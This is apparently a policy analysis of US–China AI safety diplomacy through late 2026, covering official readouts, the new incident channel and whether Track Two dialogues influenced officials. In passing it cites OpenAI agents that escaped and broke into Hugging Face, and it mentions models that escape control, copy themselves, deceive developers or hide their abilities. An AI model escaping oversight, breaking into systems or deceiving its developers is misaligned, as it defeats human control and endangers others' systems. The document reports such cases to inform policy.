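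Siddiqui and colleagues also identify a difficulty that would arise before any question of secrecy, which is that the two countries look for different things when they test models. In the tests they examined, CAICT, the Chinese think tank, listed hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography as forbidden content. American officials were more interested in whether a model made an attack easier than an ordinary internet search would. A model that recited textbook facts about a poison might therefore fail the Chinese test and pass the American one, while a model that corrected an amateur's laboratory mistakes without mentioning weapons might do the reverse. Delegates could usefully discuss this difference without revealing any test questions.

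Guest and Williams had one objection even to a general discussion. If one country's delegates insist that biological weapons should be a priority, the other side may suspect that the first country's models have become better at designing them. This was a reasonable worry in 2024, but it has become less important because developers now publish such information themselves, and a delegate who repeats it reveals nothing new. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that several companies say their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

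The same document shows that American and Chinese specialists can discuss the subject together. It came from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and its contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and CAICT. They recommend uplift studies, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and secure facilities where outsiders can test models. Bengio and colleagues also adopt Bucknall and colleagues' idea of "areas of mutual interest" and count some risk evaluations among these areas. But sharing a study is harder than agreeing that it is important, and they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

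The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it may appear. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS, was a lead author of both 2025 papers, and Guest and Williams thanked him for his help with theirs. None of the three has an author from a Chinese institution, so their judgments of what is safe to discuss mostly reflect the views of Western researchers who favour dialogue. Chinese experts might worry more about revealing weaknesses in their own models. Americans may also object for reasons other than leaks. Guest and Williams point out that the Chinese government requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a method for blocking questions about pathogens could also help block questions about politics.

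### How much secrecy explains

Experts can discuss some version of most frontier AI topics without revealing secrets. Guest and Williams found 18 such topics, all concerning the risks of advanced AI. Secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for leaving the whole subject off an agenda.

The history of the dialogues supports this conclusion. Military AI is at least as secret as commercial AI, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed it for years by keeping to principles, definitions and hypothetical cases. They could have discussed frontier models in the same way. Guest and Williams thought tests for loss of control were safer to share than tests for biological weapons, so teams that feared leaks would be expected to publish more on loss of control than on misuse. The two teams have since published much more on misuse.

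Scientists have been even less cautious. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has held that position since, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author. The papers are public, so their authors were willing to share the results with everyone.

Secrecy also did not prevent American officials from raising the subject. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American delegation at Geneva in 2024 included technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. These different aims explain the failure of the talks better than a fear of leaks does. By September 2026, Washington had even suggested that American and Chinese AI companies police themselves and share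 information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value AI talks with China for what they could reveal about the country's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States. Both sides therefore have reason to attend while saying as little as possible.

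Secrecy is better at explaining why discussions of frontier risks lack depth. Guest and Williams accept that discussions of many of their safer topics would be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. Without such information, a company scientist may feel she could learn as much by reading the other side's papers. Her employer may also forbid her to attend, in case she reveals what the company has achieved. This could be one reason few company staff attend, and their absence makes detailed discussion even harder.

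A dialogue limited by secrecy could still compare national regulations, company safety practices and definitions of a serious incident, since none of these comparisons requires sharing technical secrets. Scholars at Fudan University compared rules for frontier AI in 2026, and secrecy would not have prevented the older dialogues from doing the same once such rules existed.

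## The official record: which AI risks the two governments took up

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at only a few publicly known meetings since 2023. Each government usually publishes its own account, or readout, afterwards, and the two seldom name the same risks. Readouts are incomplete, because a delegation can raise a risk in private and omit it from the published account. But officials word them carefully, so they are a fair guide to which risks each government wants the public to know it is discussing.

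### The agreement to talk, November 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that experts from the two governments should meet. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the experts would address "the risks associated with advanced AI systems". This phrase covers much more than military AI and comes close to what specialists mean by frontier AI, but the presidents did not name any specific risks.

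China had been reluctant to discuss AI safety. Gewirtz, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden team pushed hard to get the subject on the leaders' agenda and at first got "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials disliked American export controls and saw little reason to discuss safety while competition was intensifying. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also raised the subject with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Gewirtz left open whether the Chinese were persuaded or simply gave in to American pressure. He thought Beijing eventually noticed that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that it had almost nothing to lose by agreeing to talk.

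A government that agrees to meet for those reasons hasn't necessarily accepted the other side's view of the danger.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two delegations met in Geneva six months later. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

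The list of participants makes the contrast look a little less stark. According to Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. None of the three had a job building or testing models. Yang's delegation included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates Chinese AI services. China therefore sent some of the relevant agencies, but a diplomat led them, and they probably had little freedom to start a technical discussion that the foreign ministry had not planned.

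The White House said that the two sides had exchanged views on their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. In its readout, China referred to the technology's risks and to global governance, and said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Misuse was the only danger in either text that was more specific than "risk", and the Americans had presented it partly as a complaint about China. Neither government mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks, nuclear command or loss of control. The readouts don't show whether the American experts raised extreme risks in detail.

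China-US Focus reported that the meeting ended, as expected, without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" to describe talks with considerable disagreement. Geopolitechs argued that a calm discussion was already a meaningful step when AI was among the most sensitive subjects between the two countries. That is true, but an earlier second meeting would have made it more meaningful, and the two governments did not hold one for 28 months.

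### Nuclear weapons, and then a long gap

Presidents Biden and Xi reached the best-known official agreement on AI in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is still the clearest case of both governments publicly naming the same AI danger.

The agreement was narrow. It covered how militaries use AI, regardless of a model's abilities, so a country could comply fully and still release a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen. Biden and Xi also announced no way to verify compliance, and neither government had wanted to let a machine make nuclear launch decisions.

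Concordia AI says that the nuclear statement came out of the Geneva dialogue and that the two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. The United States was partly responsible for the gap. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials in the new Trump administration openly mocked AI safety, which made a dialogue on the subject impossible because "the United States didn't even want it". Washington had pushed for talks in 2023, when Beijing was hesitant.

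Sheehan said in the same ChinaTalk conversation that in September 2025 he had asked people involved in TC260's safety framework why misuse and loss of control had become more prominent in the second version. They told him that these risks were on the agenda but that officials did not yet know what they thought about them. An exchange with American specialists might have had more influence at that point than after the Chinese government had settled its position.

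### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, his administration had become more interested. Gewirtz attributes the change to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Singer notes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. American officials began to treat dangerous capabilities as a present problem.

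The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, beef, poultry, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. According to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced four days after the summit that the two presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it, but he did not name any risk.

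The American document probably omits the promise to talk about AI more because of the document's purpose than because of the administration's priorities. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' general accounts of the summit and found that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. A promise to hold talks would have been out of place in a list of deals.

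According to Concordia AI, Treasury Secretary Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to halt the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. This was the first time in the official record that a senior figure had tied the talks to a specific frontier risk, but the description came only from the US side. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, had spoken of checking the brakes before setting off, which could refer to almost any safety problem.

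Bessent's aim leaves out accidents and loss of control, which can do great harm even if no terrorist obtains a model. Meeting it may also require more from China than from the United States, because the surest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is to withhold its weights, and the strongest models with published weights are Chinese.

Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese government shares the fear that terrorists will use AI. In the ChinaTalk conversation, recorded as the summit approached, Sheehan suggested that Americans expect attacks from foreign terrorists, while Chinese officials see terrorism as mainly domestic and fear the United States most. He called the idea "half-baked", and Gewirtz thought it was wrong. Gewirtz argued that China's leaders plan obsessively for the worst case, but had worried less about AI and biological or chemical weapons because they doubted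 that AI added much to what attackers could already do. Jordan Schneider, the host, pointed out that people in China can't discuss terrorism freely in public, so their silence is weak evidence that they aren't worried about it.

Test results showing that models help amateurs could win over Chinese officials if Gewirtz is right, but if Sheehan is right, they might accept the results and still consider the problem mostly American.

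### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report from 4 September, said that Bessent would lead the first official talks solely on AI since Trump's return to office. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent said on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". The Jerusalem Post's preview mentioned cooperation on cyberattacks.

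The meeting was less focused on AI than Chen's sources had suggested. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and spoke to reporters on 20 September. Much of what they announced concerned a new Board of Trade and which goods might qualify for lower tariffs. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry later said that the AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and was the first under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks, which the foreign ministry had run, belonged to a separate diplomatic track.

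The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Bessent as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Bessent compared AI with other cross-border activities, in which each government gains from knowing what the other is doing.

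Chinese state media reported the same talks in much vaguer terms. Xinhua, the state news agency, said without elaborating that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". It described only the trade discussion as candid, in-depth and constructive. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in the headline but summarised the meeting as consultations on economic and trade issues. The Chinese side may have been waiting for Xi to announce any agreement himself, since he was due at the White House that Thursday.

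### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Xi's statement on AI on 24 September was fuller than any in earlier Chinese readouts. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said the two countries should continue their dialogue, jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI" and keep AI under human control. He touched on two of the three main concerns of frontier safety, misuse and loss of control, but his wording was broad enough to cover scams and deepfakes as well as biological weapons.

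He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". Export controls are the most obvious way the United States guards against China in AI. His remark is much politer than China's complaint in Geneva, but the grievance seems to be the same.

The written results followed a day or two later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's text announced the US–China AI Dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same words, which had not happened after Geneva or the May summit. Both governments said they would exchange views on "risks and benefits", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, but neither specified a risk. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the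 Chinese one.

The texts matched partly because they were so general. A dialogue on risks and benefits could cover AI for farming or models that deceive their developers. The incident channel is therefore important, because it is at least meant for cases where something has gone wrong.

Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz noted at once that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. For example, American officials might treat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents as a domestic crime and say nothing to Beijing. Chinese officials might want an immediate warning, because agents able to enter one company's systems could soon enter others, including Chinese ones. Under a strict threshold, the channel would go unused until the agents reached China, when a warning would be much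 less useful.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This arrangement is separate from the incident channel, and officials will have to choose between the two when they can't tell whether a system malfunctioned or a military attacked.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship more durable. Jeffrey Prescott, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, thought people might remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" at which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. In May, Sheehan had "very low expectations" for a hotline on which the two countries would call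 each other as soon as something went wrong. The governments have since agreed to set one up, but he mostly doubted that anyone would use it.

### What the November exchange was meant to cover

Over the following weeks, Chinese officials repeated that they wanted the dialogue but tried to limit its importance. On 28 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a US–China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo Jiakun answered that China was willing to keep talking but regarded the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On 23 October, Wang Yi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control and jointly discuss rules that could apply everywhere (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). An American delegation that wanted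 a quick technical exchange might find the Chinese side more interested in global standards.

The most detailed Chinese account of the agenda is unofficial. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a state-media account, someone involved in the Chinese negotiations explains that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary sets out three possibilities:

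- The two sides could classify and grade AI risks. They would have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a severe loss of control.
- They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. The examples are models that escape or that people can no longer control.
- They could place AI within broader exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries.

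The first two would bring loss of control into the official talks in a form that engineers could work with. They also go further than anything American officials had said publicly about the channel, especially in suggesting consequences for failing to report. But a state-media commentary is a low-risk way to try out an idea, because the Chinese government can disown it.

Bessent returned to the subject in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported on 11 November. He said he had begun a new round of AI dialogue on Trump's instructions, to protect both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also spoke of exchanging practices for testing models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he wanted each side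 to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models.

This was a change from May, when Bessent presented the problem as outsiders obtaining powerful models. A country that warns another about its own model is admitting that one of its companies or laboratories has failed, possibly with no criminal involved. His November proposal could therefore cover accidents and loss of control, though he does not seem to have focused on either.

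Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. *APEC live* (2026) notes that it was their third summit of the year. Xi called for human control of AI, and Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions. Trump told the leaders at the forum that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Both presidents could endorse human control, but Trump's opposition to regulation ruled out one of the main ways to require it of companies.

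It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as forthcoming. A week later, a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, gave November as the planned date and did not indicate that the officials had met. By early December, there was no clear public confirmation of a meeting, participant list or agenda. The officials may have postponed the exchange or held it quietly. The two governments might also count their discussions around the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since the September texts are worded loosely enough to allow this. Without confirmation that it happened, the November exchange is not good evidence of progress.

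Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such a discussion would move the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them and would depend heavily on people who know how companies test their models.

### Knowledge and authority inside the two governments

Few people both understand advanced models well and have the authority to commit a government to anything. Of the meetings in Geneva and New York, one had too little technical expertise and the other had too little authority.

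In Geneva, the delegations included specialists and regulators, but their leaders were officials below cabinet rank. Yang Tao could not have promised that Chinese companies would test their models for biological misuse, and Center and Chhabra could not have lifted export controls during the talks. In New York, a vice premier and a treasury secretary could speak for their presidents, but their expertise was in economic policy and they had tariffs to settle the same weekend. They could agree that one government should warn the other about serious incidents, but could not easily define a serious incident.

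MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, citing the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason. They want a modest exchange of best practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with no formal negotiation. They would also exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. This would protect the technical discussion but remove the subject that mattered most to the Chinese delegation in Geneva.

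Presidents can do little to close the gap themselves. Gewirtz expected that leaders talking to each other would just agree that AI matters and leave other people to work out what to do about it.

In the United States, many experts on frontier AI work for companies. Singer calls frontier developers the world's leading experts on their own products and wants the government to work closely with them, while remembering that they have their own interests. They could help officials judge what to share, such as how to organise a red team (a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave), and what to withhold, such as the prompts the team uses.

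Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies test for frontier risks far less than American ones do. He thought this was partly because Chinese companies put so much effort into complying with mandatory rules, while American companies had faced few rules and put theirs into voluntary testing. Chinese officials may therefore know less about the dangers of their country's models than American officials know about theirs, even though China regulates its models more tightly.

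One exception is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the laboratory's results resembled those of his company. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also leads a Chinese working group on technical standards for AI safety, so he could help connect the scientists with the officials who negotiate.

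The Chinese bureaucracy also seemed divided. After Mythos, some contacts told Sheehan that Chinese officials considered it one more cyber problem of a kind they had handled for years. Others told him that officials were "pretty shook" and wanted to talk. An American negotiator could thus get very different answers depending on whether the commerce ministry, the foreign ministry or the Cyberspace Administration sent the delegation.

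### Why it matters that the Treasury leads

The Treasury's role in 2026 affected which Chinese officials the Americans met. Bessent's usual counterpart is He Lifeng, and they meet through the trade mechanism, which China's commerce ministry reports on. In 2024, the State Department and the National Security Council led the American side and met the foreign ministry. China's AI regulator does not lead the Chinese delegation under either arrangement.

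The Treasury, as the lead department, also brings its own concerns. Singer reports that Bessent had warned that AI could be used for large-scale attacks on American banks and had urged the financial sector to prepare. Criminal attacks on banks are a natural concern for a finance minister, and preventing them fits his stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. A model that hides its abilities from its developers is further from the Treasury's usual business. This may help explain why misuse came first, although Kimmel's poll suggests that many American experts outside the Treasury would also have started with misuse. Bessent's November speech also shows that a Treasury agenda can widen.

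Putting AI into trade talks makes it more vulnerable to other disputes. An argument over rare earths or chips could get a weekend of meetings cancelled, including the AI session, and negotiators could use safety as leverage. But a standalone dialogue can lapse, as the Geneva dialogue did after a single session. The trade mechanism had reached its eighth round by September 2026, and both governments had strong economic reasons to hold a ninth. AI had gone without a formal meeting for more than two years, so regular access to a vice premier was probably worth some loss of focus.

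The incident channel could give the technical agencies a larger role, because a Treasury official who received a warning about an escaped model would need someone who could judge whether it was dangerous. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Risks named at each meeting

The table below lists the risks that each government publicly connected with AI at these meetings. "Both" means the two governments named the risk together. "US" or "China" means the risk appears only in that side's account, and a dash means it appears in neither account.

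| Risk | Woodside, Nov 2023 | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, Nov 2024 | Beijing, May 2026 | New York, Sept 2026 | Washington, Sept 2026 | Shenzhen, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | – | – | Both | – | – | – | US (military decisions in general) |
| Misuse by non-state actors | – | US (misuse in general) | – | US | – | China (misuse in general) | – |
| Cyberattacks | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
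| Biological weapons | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Loss of control | – | – | – | – | – | China | China |
| Pace of development | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The entries for loss of control are based on Xi's remarks about human control, which he could have meant in a weaker sense. According to *APEC live*, Trump and Xi also discussed nuclear arms with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The table omits this discussion because the published summary does not connect it with AI.

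By December 2026, the two governments had created a dialogue broad enough to include frontier safety and had promised to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not publicly agreed on any non-military danger that either should prevent, or on any test that a model should pass before release. The original claim that the dialogues neglect frontier safety is therefore still fairly accurate about the agenda's contents, although the agenda's title now covers the subject.

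The empty rows for cyberattacks and biological weapons are surprising, because a model's hacking ability had revived the talks and American experts considered biological misuse one of the most promising subjects for talks. Officials very likely discussed cyberattacks in New York, but they may have preferred not to say so because each government accuses the other of hacking.

The last row, on the pace of development, is empty because officials had little to negotiate. Trump thought slowing down would help China catch up, and Beijing had dismissed a proposed slowdown as fearmongering.

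## Whether ideas from unofficial dialogues reached officials

If officials never take up ideas from unofficial dialogues, it hardly matters which risks those dialogues leave out. Organisers say that some of their ideas do reach officials, but they have an interest in saying so. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, tells them to examine how a dialogue passes its ideas to policymakers, so an organiser who can point to a presidential statement as evidence of influence will find it easier to raise money.

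### How an idea travels

The Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a study of security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, describes three steps. Participants get used to the other side's way of thinking, adapt what they have heard until it makes sense at home, and then pass it to policymakers.

Participants can pass ideas to officials by briefing them after a meeting, or by advising or joining a government. The University of Ottawa's *Dialogue amidst conflict* describes a South Asian programme with about 70 participants, many of them former office-holders who "still have the ears of their successors". On AI, China Focus gives the example of Jade Leung, who worked at GovAI and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

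Officials can also borrow a dialogue's vocabulary, though China Focus found no mechanism for getting the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. A proposal can instead wait until political conditions allow officials to take it up. At Brookings' event in January 2025, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS said that governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly and that academics should do the research beforehand.

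Official work has also influenced the unofficial dialogues. Xiao said that the two teams were encouraged to write their glossary by an official one. The five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

Jones (2026), in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements*, concludes that Track Two dialogues rarely lead directly to an official agreement. More often they create new contacts or let people consider new ideas outside formal negotiations. This conclusion is easier to believe because Jones helps run the Ottawa programme and so has reason to claim more. Paffenholz and Hashem (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, examine the wars in Yemen and Syria. They describe some successes but spend nearly twice as many pages on the obstacles.

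Influence is hard to prove because successful participants often hide it. Jones says his group tries to feed in its ideas "quietly", and Guest and colleagues point out that a good proposal can become controversial once people know who thought of it. If officials do not credit a dialogue, that is only weak evidence that it had no influence. This secrecy also makes organisers' claims difficult to check.

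### The Pugwash conferences and the test ban

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control. One of their proposals is unusually easy to trace. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, but the Soviets suspected the inspectors would spy.

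In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspectors. On 19 December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept three automatic stations on Soviet soil. This link is better supported than most claims about unofficial diplomacy, because the proposal was specific, the offer came soon afterwards, and it was made in a letter from a head of government.

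Even so, the scientists cannot take all the credit for Khrushchev's offer. The Cuban missile crisis in October had given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement. The idea of the black boxes had reached the top of the Soviet government within three months, but the two governments still disagreed about inspections. The treaty they signed in August 1963 therefore left out underground tests and didn't need the boxes.

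Pugwash had better access to officials in Moscow than in Washington. Guest and colleagues note that the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. In the United States, the conferences lost credibility because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman reputed to favour communism. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 (Global Brief, *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy*, 2015).

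The AI dialogues have a similar imbalance. According to China Focus, Chinese AI governance institutions work close to the state, while the Americans who attend dialogues have little to do with those who brief Congress on AI strategy. Ideas from these meetings may therefore reach officials in Beijing more easily than those in Washington.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons early on. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of their war games, said in January 2025 that their first attempt at using scenarios included nuclear use. The teams publicly endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions in April 2024, and Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima seven months later.

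People connected with the dialogue describe its role differently. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said agreement on human control had "come to light" in the talks and the presidents had then endorsed the principle. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

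Forrest's account does not fit the dates. The teams published the glossary in August 2024, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already called for a global accord on the subject in a June 2023 speech (Deccan Herald, *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). The China specialist Bonnie Glaser said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House was interested in discussing such limits with Beijing. Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations must have begun by late 2023.

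The Americans therefore had the idea well before the glossary came out, but they lacked China's consent. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere.

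The dialogue could have helped overcome this resistance. Xiao said that nearly 30 Chinese experts had contributed to the project in some way. Some of them could have assured officials that the American proposal was not a trap, since they had worked through the dangers themselves. This is the most plausible way the dialogue could have influenced the statement, but no public account from a Chinese official confirms it.

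Former American officials credit government diplomacy. Sullivan calls Track 2 discussions valuable but does not connect them to the Lima statement, and he insists that nothing can replace direct talks between governments. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes the agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy". Daniel Remler, one of its two writers, led AI policy at the State Department under Biden. These former officials also have an interest in claiming credit, but they were closer to the negotiations than Forrest was.

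The wording of the presidents' statement does not show whether it drew on the dialogue. The glossary group had discussed the term "meaningful human control", and the statement refers to "human control", but diplomats had used that phrase for years in United Nations debates about autonomous weapons. At least one other unofficial dialogue covered AI and nuclear command, according to DefenseScoop, which reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, was involved in it. Kahl had also served in Biden's Pentagon before he led the Brookings team, so he could have brought the government's thinking into the dialogue as easily as he could have passed the dialogue's ideas to officials.

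MacCarthy and Schonander also credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Hass's low opinion of how the two governments prepared for the meeting.

### Red lines and emergency warnings

IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to some Chinese officials in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended the talks said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical. Either the Chinese diplomats had not heard about the red lines or the scientists' arguments had not persuaded them.

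Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese leaders considered loss of control "a bit abstract" because they were more interested in applying AI across the economy. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was poorly placed to change their minds. At the January 2025 event, Hass said his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence than the Americans, and Dong Ting of CISS agreed that there was a gap. She thought Chinese researchers tended to see intelligence as something people keep building through experience and never complete, and that many preferred to improve practical systems.

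Some later Chinese texts are closer to the red lines. The first version of TC260's safety framework mentioned AI that copies itself, six months after the scientists had said that no AI system should copy itself autonomously. Xiao reports that the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in July 2026 called for maintaining a safety "bottom line". IDAIS may have influenced either text, but researchers outside IDAIS had also written about self-replication, and "bottom line" is a stock phrase in Chinese politics.

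At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). His wording is even further from the scientists' because he did not name any particular behaviour that AI systems must avoid.

Officials were interested in a channel for AI emergencies before the IDAIS scientists called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, so the later agreement to create the incident channel does not by itself show that the scientists' ideas reached them. The scientists made their call in Venice in September 2024, two years before the governments agreed to create the channel. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced at the Woodside summit in November 2023 that the two countries needed a kind of red phone for AI emergencies. By January 2024, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a Brookings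 article had recommended that the two governments share information about AI incidents, but that was also after the summit.

Xiao was probably developing an idea that officials already had when she proposed, on 3 September 2026, that they start small by having agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI. American officials had told the Los Angeles Times in May that they were exploring an emergency channel, so her proposal may not explain why Bessent's team proposed a notification mechanism in New York 17 days later.

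The table grades the public evidence that unofficial dialogues influenced each of these official results.

| Idea | Participants' claims | Timing | Matching language | Officials' confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Strong, but from interested parties | Mixed: early private talks, but a White House proposal by June 2023 | Close, but the phrase was common | None in public; former US officials credit diplomacy |
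| IDAIS red lines | Moderate: the scientists say they briefed Chinese officials | Mixed: before TC260's framework, but no visible effect in Geneva | Weak | None in public |
| Emergency preparedness | Weak | Poor: official interest came first | Partial | None in public |

None of the three cases is as well documented as the black boxes. The closest is human control, which is a military idea. For frontier safety, the evidence shows that scientists presented their proposals to officials, but not that officials acted on them.

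### Mythos and the return of official talks

Journalists and officials gave a simpler explanation for the 2026 talks, which was that Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened people in both capitals. Geopolitechs reported that a US Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that officials attributed the quiet discussions of an emergency channel to shared alarm over Mythos.

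Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, without success. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he told the newspaper. A meeting with leaders of the largest American banks about their vulnerabilities had "spooked" Bessent, and he had privately recommended government reviews of new models.

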